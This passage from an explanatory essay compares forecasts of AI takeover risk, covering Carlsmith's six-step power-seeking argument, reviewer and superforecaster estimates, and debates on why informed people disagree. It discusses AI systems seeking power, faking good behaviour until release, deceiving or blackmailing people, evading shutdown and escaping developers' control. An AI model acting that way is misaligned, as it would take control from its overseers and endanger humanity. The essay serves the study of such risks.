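Disagreement within a single group is harder to explain away. Some of the spread in ESPAI is probably noise. When Kauk repeated a question to the same model at the same setting, the answer often changed, and these changes made up nearly half of the variation among single answers. People may be just as inconsistent, but a survey that asks each person once can't detect it. Still, someone who answers 0% is unlikely to answer 70% on another day, or the reverse.

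In the debate project, the two camps gave 0.1% and 25% for the same event by the same date. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how common either view is. But both camps had a precise definition and plenty of time to think about it, so the gap wasn't simply due to confusion about the question.

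## What happens when the probability is built up step by step?

Joseph Carlsmith split the risk of a permanent AI takeover by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. Other people who worked through the same argument got answers from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Their estimates for each step show where they disagree, while most surveys collect only the final number.

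### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, released his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. It is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so they would have a reason to seek it unless their developers gave them the right goals.

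Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power against our wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
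| High-impact failure: some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Loss of control: this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate for losing control to AI in this way is therefore 5.4%. This leaves out the last step, which only concerns how bad that would be. A 2100 deadline would raise the estimate.

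The two 40% steps lower the total most. On alignment, Carlsmith worries that developers pick systems that behave well in tests, without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a system has to be quite unusual to fake good behaviour until its release. On loss of control, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. After damage on that scale, governments might ban some systems or agree on international limits, as some countries cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents.

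He treated the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for every step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he had put the bottom of the range at 0.1%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He didn't say which steps had changed, but he had already told one reviewer that he was thinking of raising the loss-of-control step. If AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do far more. In 2023 he also wrote that he had come to trust his intuitive scepticism less, because new language models kept surprising him at a gut level with abilities that he had expected on paper.

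It doesn't take much to double the total. For example, raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% and loss of control from 40% to 55% is enough:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11

Carlsmith was still worried in 2025, when he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more concerned about misalignment than what he took to be the median view at Anthropic.

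### What other people put in

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, for reviews. It later paid for a group of superforecasters to go through the same steps. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views as a team, and made their final changes in May 2023. The table gives the superforecasters' medians and the answers of the nine named reviewers who used Carlsmith's steps.

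| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Loss of control | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
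| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters thought the early steps were more likely than Carlsmith did. Their medians for feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. But they thought the later steps were less likely, especially loss of control, which they put at 5%, compared with his 40%. They thought that misaligned AI might well do enormous damage, but that people would almost certainly stop it before it took over.

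They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Their overall 1% therefore excludes takeovers they didn't consider catastrophic, so it understates the chance they gave to humans losing control. Dividing the 1% by 40% suggests a 2.5% chance of losing control, while multiplying their medians up to that step gives only 0.5%. The medians needn't multiply out exactly, as with Metaculus's linked questions. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

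The reviewers also disagree most sharply about alignment difficulty and loss of control, where Thorstad's answers are hundreds of times lower than some of the others'. Thorstad wanted a better argument that capable systems would seek power at all, and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. Disagreement among the other reviewers is spread fairly evenly across the steps. Wallace's low total comes almost entirely from doubting that anyone will build such systems by 2070, and Garfinkel's partly from thinking that developers may find it easy to select against power-seeking.

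Some of the agreement in the table may come from anchoring. Four of the nine reviewers gave exactly 80% for incentives, the same figure as in Carlsmith's report, which they had already read. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, avoided this by filling in the steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and still reached a similar total. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Shah got 3%, and would have said about 4% after rethinking one step.

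### Would a disaster bring people to their senses?

The loss-of-control step depends a lot on how people would react to a first disaster. Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave the highest estimate of any reviewer, expects them to fail to act on it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and notes that governments still hadn't stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous. If they can't ban something that only a few academics want, he argues, they are unlikely to restrain an industry with huge profits at stake.

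Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but brought up Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, where much smaller disasters changed policy. He imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control. He expected such an event to lead to research bans, and perhaps to threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such an event very unlikely. He thought an AI system capable of that much harm would probably be capable of killing everyone, so probably no one would survive to respond.

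This disagreement is partly about how AI improves. If its abilities grow gradually, there should be years when systems can do serious damage but people can still stop them. If the abilities jump, that period may last only a few days.

### Small differences multiply

Lifland's and Aschenbrenner's answers differ by at most a factor of four on any step, but the differences multiply, so Lifland's total is about 58 times Aschenbrenner's. Lifland's answer is 2.6 times Aschenbrenner's on feasibility, 1.1 times on incentives, 1.9 times on alignment difficulty, 1.4 times on high-impact failure, 4 times on loss of control and 1.9 times on catastrophe.

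The effect is easiest to see when all six steps have the same probability:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

If someone thinks each step is slightly less likely than not, their total is about the same as the XPT superforecasters' estimate for extinction (0.38%). At 60% a step, the total is close to the AI researchers' 5%, and at 80% it is close to the summit attendees' 25%. These matches show that people's totals can differ by a factor of 60 without wildly different views about any one step. They don't show how the groups got their answers, because the groups were estimating different events and mostly didn't multiply probabilities.

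It also makes the totals sensitive to small changes in the estimates for each step. Few people can tell whether they are 60% or 70% confident in a claim such as "alignment will be hard", yet raising every step from 60% to 70% multiplies the total by about two and a half.

### Bates's distributions

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argued that single numbers are the wrong input when people are this uncertain. Bates entered the paper in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the chance of an AI catastrophe, given AGI, at about 15%. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that someone builds AGI and set no deadline, so the results aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

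When Bates averaged the answers to each step and multiplied the averages, the risk came to 18.7%. Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations:

1. For the first step, pick one respondent's answer at random.
2. Do the same for every other step, usually landing on different respondents.
3. Multiply the chosen answers to get one possible value for the risk.
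4. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at the spread of the results.

The results ranged over several orders of magnitude. About half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates presented their geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate.

Low values are so common because a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that total. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is small, but might live in one where it could be very large. Bates therefore wanted funders to spend more on finding out which kind of world this is, and thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over.

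On that question, the self-described experts put the AI system's chance of succeeding at 76% on average, compared with 57% for all respondents. This was the only large difference between the groups, and it accounts for most of the gap between their totals. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most on this step.

The 1.6% is much less convincing than the spread, because it depends on the choice of average. If one of the simulated risks is the true one and we don't know which, the chance of a catastrophe is their ordinary mean. Bates puts that at around 15%, which is no lower than the Future Fund's estimate. Taking uncertainty into account therefore doesn't by itself lower the estimate. Bates acknowledges that people could argue over which average gives fair betting odds.

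Picking each step's answer from a different person can also lower the average estimate. Suppose one respondent gives 90% for both steps of a two-step argument and another gives 10% for both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 25%, because half of the combinations pair one person's 90% with the other's 10%. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are related in this way.

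Bates also acknowledged that the spread of opinion among 42 people who read the same forums isn't necessarily a good guide to how uncertain the future is, and that the model assumes only one AGI ever matters, whereas in practice people might have to contain one system after another.

### Does a long chain give too low an answer?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method was bound to produce a small number. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected this habit more than the evidence. Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

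Soares's own answers show how hard the fallacy is to avoid. He got 77% with a three-step version of the argument, but 69% when he quickly filled in all six steps, even though he was writing about the fallacy at the time.

The multiplication itself is correct as long as each probability really does assume that the earlier steps have happened. The trouble is that people find this hard to imagine. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the world handles AI badly or well. If badly, each of six steps has an 80% chance, and if well, a 20% chance. Before anyone knows how the coin landed, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying six of them gives 1.6%. The true figure is eight times as high:

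0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.13

Once a few steps have gone wrong, the world is probably bad at handling AI, so the probability that each later step also goes wrong should be close to 80%. A forecaster who keeps using 50% is ignoring the evidence from the earlier steps.

A chain also leaves out disasters that don't follow its steps. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith accepted that this made his total a minimum and would have added a percentage point or two. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk.

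In the two cases where people gave both a step-by-step estimate and a direct one, the direct estimate was higher. Kokotajlo's six steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Bates's respondents gave an average of 23% when asked directly, compared with 18.7% from their steps. We would expect this if step-by-step estimates understate the risk, though people may also exaggerate when they estimate a vivid disaster directly.

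Carlsmith tried rewriting the argument in hopeful terms, as the chance that each step *won't* happen. Soares replied that this changes nothing, because humanity still survives if any one step fails. He offered a version in which survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right:

| For humanity to survive to 2070, it needs | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 20 years to prepare | 50% |
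| A fairly easy alignment problem | 75% |
| A competent research culture that takes alignment seriously | 60% |
| All three | 22.5% |

Soares chose these numbers for illustration, not as his real estimates, to show that the same moderate-sounding uncertainty produces a 77.5% chance of doom when survival is the outcome that requires several steps. Carlsmith objected that humanity doesn't strictly need all three. A mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem, and people might get by with 15 years. If so, Soares's chain overstates the risk because it ignores other ways to survive, just as Carlsmith's own chain might understate it by ignoring other ways to reach doom.

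Neither of them thinks that every argument should have few steps. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. That prediction requires several unlikely events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* added that good forecasters often split questions up, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. But the longest chain this commenter could remember using had four steps.

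A long chain doesn't have to give a small answer either. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) goes through eleven reasons why AI might not lead to doom, and multiplying the chances that each one fails gives 42%. The author then gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median in LEAP's 2026 survey was a 0.88% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.4%

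A year earlier, the same author had published a final estimate of 3.38%, although the eleven steps had already given 37.5%. Nearly all of the fivefold rise since then came from the author trusting the chain more, and so discounting its result less, rather than from changes to the steps.

### What AI progress has settled

Doubts that anyone could build such systems by 2070 are much harder to justify now than when Carlsmith published his numbers. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes a huge improvement in AI agents since mid-2025 and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. Systems that can plan and also beat the best humans at some kinds of research already meet much of Carlsmith's description. Companies also clearly have incentives to build such systems, since they are building agents as fast as they can.

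Setting feasibility and incentives to 100% and leaving Carlsmith's other 2021 answers alone nearly doubles his total:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The same change affects other people's estimates very differently. Wallace's 2% becomes 21%, because he had given only a 10% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070. Aschenbrenner's 0.5% becomes 2.6%. Thorstad's estimate is still about one in 700,000, because his doubts were mostly about whether AI would seek power and keep it.

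In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith explains why some people should have expected to become more worried. In his 2021 numbers, the risk was 7.9% if such systems became feasible by 2070 and zero if they didn't. He thought there was a 65% chance that they would, so he should have expected his estimate to be more likely to rise than to fall, even if he learned nothing new about alignment.

The early arrival of these systems may also change the probabilities of the later steps. Carlsmith had counted on up to 50 years of progress in alignment, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. LEAP's experts likewise thought a catastrophe several times more likely if AI progress is rapid. But recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control have given people some of the warning that Carlsmith hoped for. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports that more than 1,300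 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help pace development. Its author became more hopeful that humans could identify and stop a misaligned AGI, but put the chance at only 30%.

None of these incidents caused close to a trillion dollars of damage, so they provide little evidence about whether people could stop a much more capable system. According to Axios's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The loss-of-control step, on which Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' estimates differed eightfold, therefore remains almost untested.

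## Why do informed people still disagree after hearing each other's arguments?

Twenty-two people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed about AI. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Most participants could by then state the other side's arguments fairly accurately, but the two sides still weighed them very differently.

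The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. In the project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or unrecoverable collapse.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The two sides might not have understood each other, or might have expected different things to happen by 2030. They might have agreed about the next few years but disagreed about the rest of the century and beyond. Or the real disagreement might have been about something broader than AI, such as how to predict events that have never happened.

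### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the XPT and put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement recommended them.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The sceptics did extra reading on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

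The debate itself explains little of the small change in the medians. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring. A fourth went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't kill everyone, so their estimate of the chance that humans lose control may not have fallen. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic raised their estimate after noticing an even chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, which meant it was already too low.

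Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. At the end of the study, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's position mostly matched what the other group wrote. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Listing the other side's arguments is also a fairly easy test of understanding.

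The two groups still disagreed when the question did not depend on whether a few people would survive. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%. The ratio between these estimates is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the difference is still very large.

### How to measure a crux

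If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, some event before 2030 should bring their views together. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate events and tested a few dozen. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. The researchers could then calculate what each person's estimate should be if the event didn't happen, because the two estimates, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not, must average to the person's current one.

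One of their examples is a person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The researchers scored each crux by its "value of information", which is how far a person should expect the answer to move them. They measured the distance between an old estimate p and a new estimate q with a standard formula from information theory:

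D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

In the example, the distance is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.006 if it doesn't, so the expected distance is:

0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.006 ≈ 0.029

A perfect crux, one that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, would score 0.562 for the same person, so the example provides about 5% as much information. The best question for the typical concerned participant also provided about 5%, and the best question for the typical sceptic provided nearly 10%.

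For each group, the strongest crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If the median XPT superforecaster's estimate rose to 5% or more, the median sceptic's would go from 0.1% to 1%. Participants probably trusted certain people, mostly on their own side, to change their minds only for good reasons.

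### The best shared crux

The question whose answer was most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

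The researchers work through the numbers for the pair in the middle of the ranking, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Current estimate of catastrophe | Estimate if they do | Estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are currently 22.7 percentage points apart. They would be 30.3 points apart if evaluators found the abilities and 19.2 points apart if they didn't. Combining their two forecasts for the crux (through the geometric mean of the odds) gives a 22% chance, so the expected gap is:

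0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

The answer should therefore close the gap by about one point, or 5%. Alarming evidence would push Yael and Blake further apart, because it would make Yael much more worried but barely affect Blake. If there were no sign of the abilities by 2030, Yael would worry a little less and the two would move closer.

Even that 5% depends on giving some weight to Blake's lower forecast for the crux. Using Yael's own forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. If Yael expected the evidence to lower their estimate, they would have to lower it now to be consistent, just as the sceptic who expected to go up had to go up at once. Sceptics' very low estimates also limit how likely any crux is to raise them much. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%.

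Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, and two would go to 5%. The concerned participants disagreed about whether their estimates would rise or fall. One, called Ume, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a hostile AI with these abilities would hide them, so one that demonstrated them openly would probably be safe.

The question stays open until the end of 2030, but the evidence since 2023 has made "yes" more likely. AI agents can now do much longer tasks without help, and some AI systems have escaped their developers' control. That makes the sceptics' 1% look too low. But escaping for a while doesn't show that a system can keep itself running against a determined effort to stop it, which several participants considered the hardest of the three abilities.

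Most other progress in AI was unlikely to narrow the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, but neither group expected such a success to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much. AI's later breakthroughs in mathematics were therefore unlikely to bring the two sides together.

All these calculations assume that people know what would change their minds, and they may not. Concerned participants often said that new policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI. Researchers also asked them about two AI incidents with large and growing death tolls. The median concerned participant first said that the incidents would raise their estimate to 37%. When the researchers asked again and allowed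 an hour instead of ten minutes, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting point.

### Better questions from interviews

Perhaps the project didn't find the right questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of extinction from AI, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then forecast how much the answer to each question would change their own estimates. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

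Even so, the best question in the comparison provided only 6.3% of the maximum information. It was about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectively. The next best, at 3.6%, was about control, in the form of an "administrative disempowerment" in which AI systems in some country would, for example, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or freeze the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year.

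McCaslin and colleagues found that superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also cared about whether alignment had succeeded. The adversarial collaboration found the same pattern. But McCaslin and colleagues compared worried experts with sceptical superforecasters, so the difference could come from their opinions about AI or from their training as forecasters.

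### The year AI displaces humans

The two groups differed far more about the long run. Participants estimated when they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, the closest measure here of loss of control. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

A person who names a year presumably thinks displacement is more likely than not by then. If so, the typical concerned participant gave it about an even chance by 2045, roughly twice the group's estimate for a catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' date is compatible with a wide range of probabilities for this century. If the chance were the same every year from 2023, a 50% chance by 2450 would imply this chance by 2100:

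1 − 0.5^(77/427) ≈ 0.12

That is about a hundred times the sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe. It assumes a constant rate, and a sceptic who expects a slow build-up would give a lower figure for this century. But the comparison shows that we can infer very little about a sceptic's view of human control from a 0.12% estimate for catastrophe.

The displacement question doesn't measure harm, since it counts a willing handover to AI but wouldn't count a cruel human dictator who used AI to stay in power.

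Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics' median chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics thought the remaining few per cent of tasks might take a long time, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people will build such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

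The groups came closest to agreeing when the researchers extended the period to 1,000 years and broadened the question to whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
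| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group puts the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The 30% is rough, since the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%. The concerned participants saw this century as the dangerous one and thought humanity would be fairly safe if it got through it, while the sceptics expected the danger to last.

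This isn't agreement about control, because the outcomes include misery that people cause with AI and exclude a comfortable life under AI rule. The concerned group was also more hopeful about the best case, giving a 38% chance that the world in 2100 will have powerful AI and life satisfaction above 8 out of 10, compared with the sceptics' 13.5%. Sceptics were more likely to expect something in between.

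### How soon will AI far exceed humans?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written debate fell into four disputes, one of which was about how soon AI could become dangerous. Sceptics thought dangerous AI would require new breakthroughs and much better robots, and that companies would take years to adopt new technology. Concerned participants thought developers could build dangerous AI by combining existing methods, that AI would speed up AI research, and that a system without a body could get people to act for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them.

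Kim, a sceptic, objected that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. Trucks carry truck parts, for example, and computer chips help engineers design chips. Kim also doubted that researchers' brainpower was the bottleneck, since Google could afford to hire many more AI researchers and chose not to. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that talented researchers are hard to find and take years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI that does research instantly and run it cheaply. Dean, another sceptic, pointed out that the copies would still need data centres, which are slow to build.

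More recent forecasts make disagreement about AGI's arrival a less promising explanation for the wider split between experts and superforecasters. The eighth LEAP wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all these views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50% = 40%.

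The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier middle date of 2047. Superforecasters expected faster progress in the short run too. They forecast that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. Yet in LEAP's next wave, the median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, compared with the experts' 2%. Their lower estimate evidently didn't come from expecting AGI later. They may still expect a longer delay between AGI and AI that no one could stop, which accounted for most of the extra time in the 2023 sceptics' forecasts.

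The timing of AGI is also uncertain for everyone. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that every group of experts has moved its AGI forecasts to earlier dates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

Even if people agreed about speed, they could disagree about whether it makes catastrophe more likely. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Across the two groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. Two members of the concerned group, Vincent and Stella, would change their estimates of the risk in opposite directions. Vincent would go up to 60%, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy could probably also destroy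 the world. Stella would go down to 1%, because the rules for counting growth excluded output from AI outside human control, so such growth would suggest that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

### Would AI acquire dangerous goals?

Concerned participants, like Carlsmith, expected AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. They thought even a modest goal could lead a system to seek power, and that developers would struggle to specify one that didn't. Stella also worried that training on human behaviour would teach AI to imitate people without acquiring their motives, much as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like one. Such a system might behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones.

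The sceptics replied that very few of the goals an AI could have require killing everyone. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches at home, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Dean argued that deception uses up an AI system's resources and makes it perform worse, so honest systems would tend to outcompete deceptive ones. Others thought AI would learn human values from human data. They accepted that an AI might seek power, but wanted to see it happen before treating it as likely.

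AI could kill people without being hostile to them, by using the land, energy and materials they need. Many species have died out because humans wanted their habitat. Blake, a sceptic, replied that a truly intelligent system would be wiser than this, and that worried people imagine it as a "digital T-Rex" obsessed with resources. Blake may be right, but great ability at science or strategy doesn't guarantee concern for human life.

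Humans could lose control to a benevolent AI. One anonymous sceptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would of course take power, and that they would usually be upset if it didn't, because they expected its values to be at least somewhat pro-human. This person would count as an optimist in a survey about extinction, although they expect AI to end up in charge.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

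This dispute is about extinction rather than control, since AI systems could govern the world without humanity dying out. It still had a large effect on the estimates, because the project counted an outcome as a catastrophe only if humanity died out or collapsed.

Sceptics stressed that people are widely scattered. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town of nearly 10,000 reachable only by air or sea, and Ike mentioned the more than seven million people living by subsistence in rural Papua New Guinea. Kim added that the AI systems most able to exterminate humanity would have the least reason to, because humans would pose no threat to them. Concerned participants answered that a superintelligent AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or spend years reshaping the world until few people lived out of its reach.

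The two sides found some common ground here. Pascal, from the concerned group, suggested that the important question is what share of its resources an AI would need to kill everyone. If AI makes the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy becomes about 66 times as large, and Pascal thought AI would probably still need more than a thousandth of its resources. At 30% a year, it becomes about 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought a thousandth would probably be enough. Flint, a sceptic, agreed that they would be swayed if AI needed so small a share, and Claire thought it might matter. Much of this dispute is therefore about how powerful AI will become.

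### Would society respond in time?

James, a sceptic, compared society to an immune system. He argued that people would react when AI did something bad, so early harm needn't be followed by worse harm. Other sceptics expected developers to test important systems thoroughly and governments to step in, as regulators had done with self-driving cars.

Riley, from the concerned group, pointed to nuclear near misses, the spread of nuclear weapons and the slow response to climate change. Regulation usually comes years after the first problems. Riley also said a company might go ahead despite knowing the danger if its managers saw a small chance of causing a catastrophe and a much larger chance of becoming extremely rich. The company would keep the wealth while everyone shared the risk, so without some agreement between companies, many would take the gamble.

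The answer matters as much for control as for extinction, because a society that reacts in time could stop an AI takeover whether or not it would kill everyone. A separate group of superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's steps were also most optimistic on this point. James noticed that the two camps' forecasts might depend on each other. His was low partly because worried people were working on the problem, so he would have less reason for optimism if everyone became as relaxed as he was. Theirs may have been high partly because people like him were not worried.

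### Base rates or a more intelligent species?

These disputes reflected a more general disagreement about where to start. Sceptics started from the fact that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. Blake listed earlier alarms that had come to little, including overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. Concerned participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. They argued that humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, so people should expect trouble when something much more capable than humans appears.

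Both comparisons have weaknesses. People can only ever observe a past in which humanity survived, so a long record of survival is less reassuring than it looks. And humans design and train AI, whereas no species designed or trained the humans who displaced it. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had assumed. The analogy with displaced species seems stronger for loss of control than for extinction, since many species survive alongside humans but none decides what happens to its habitat.

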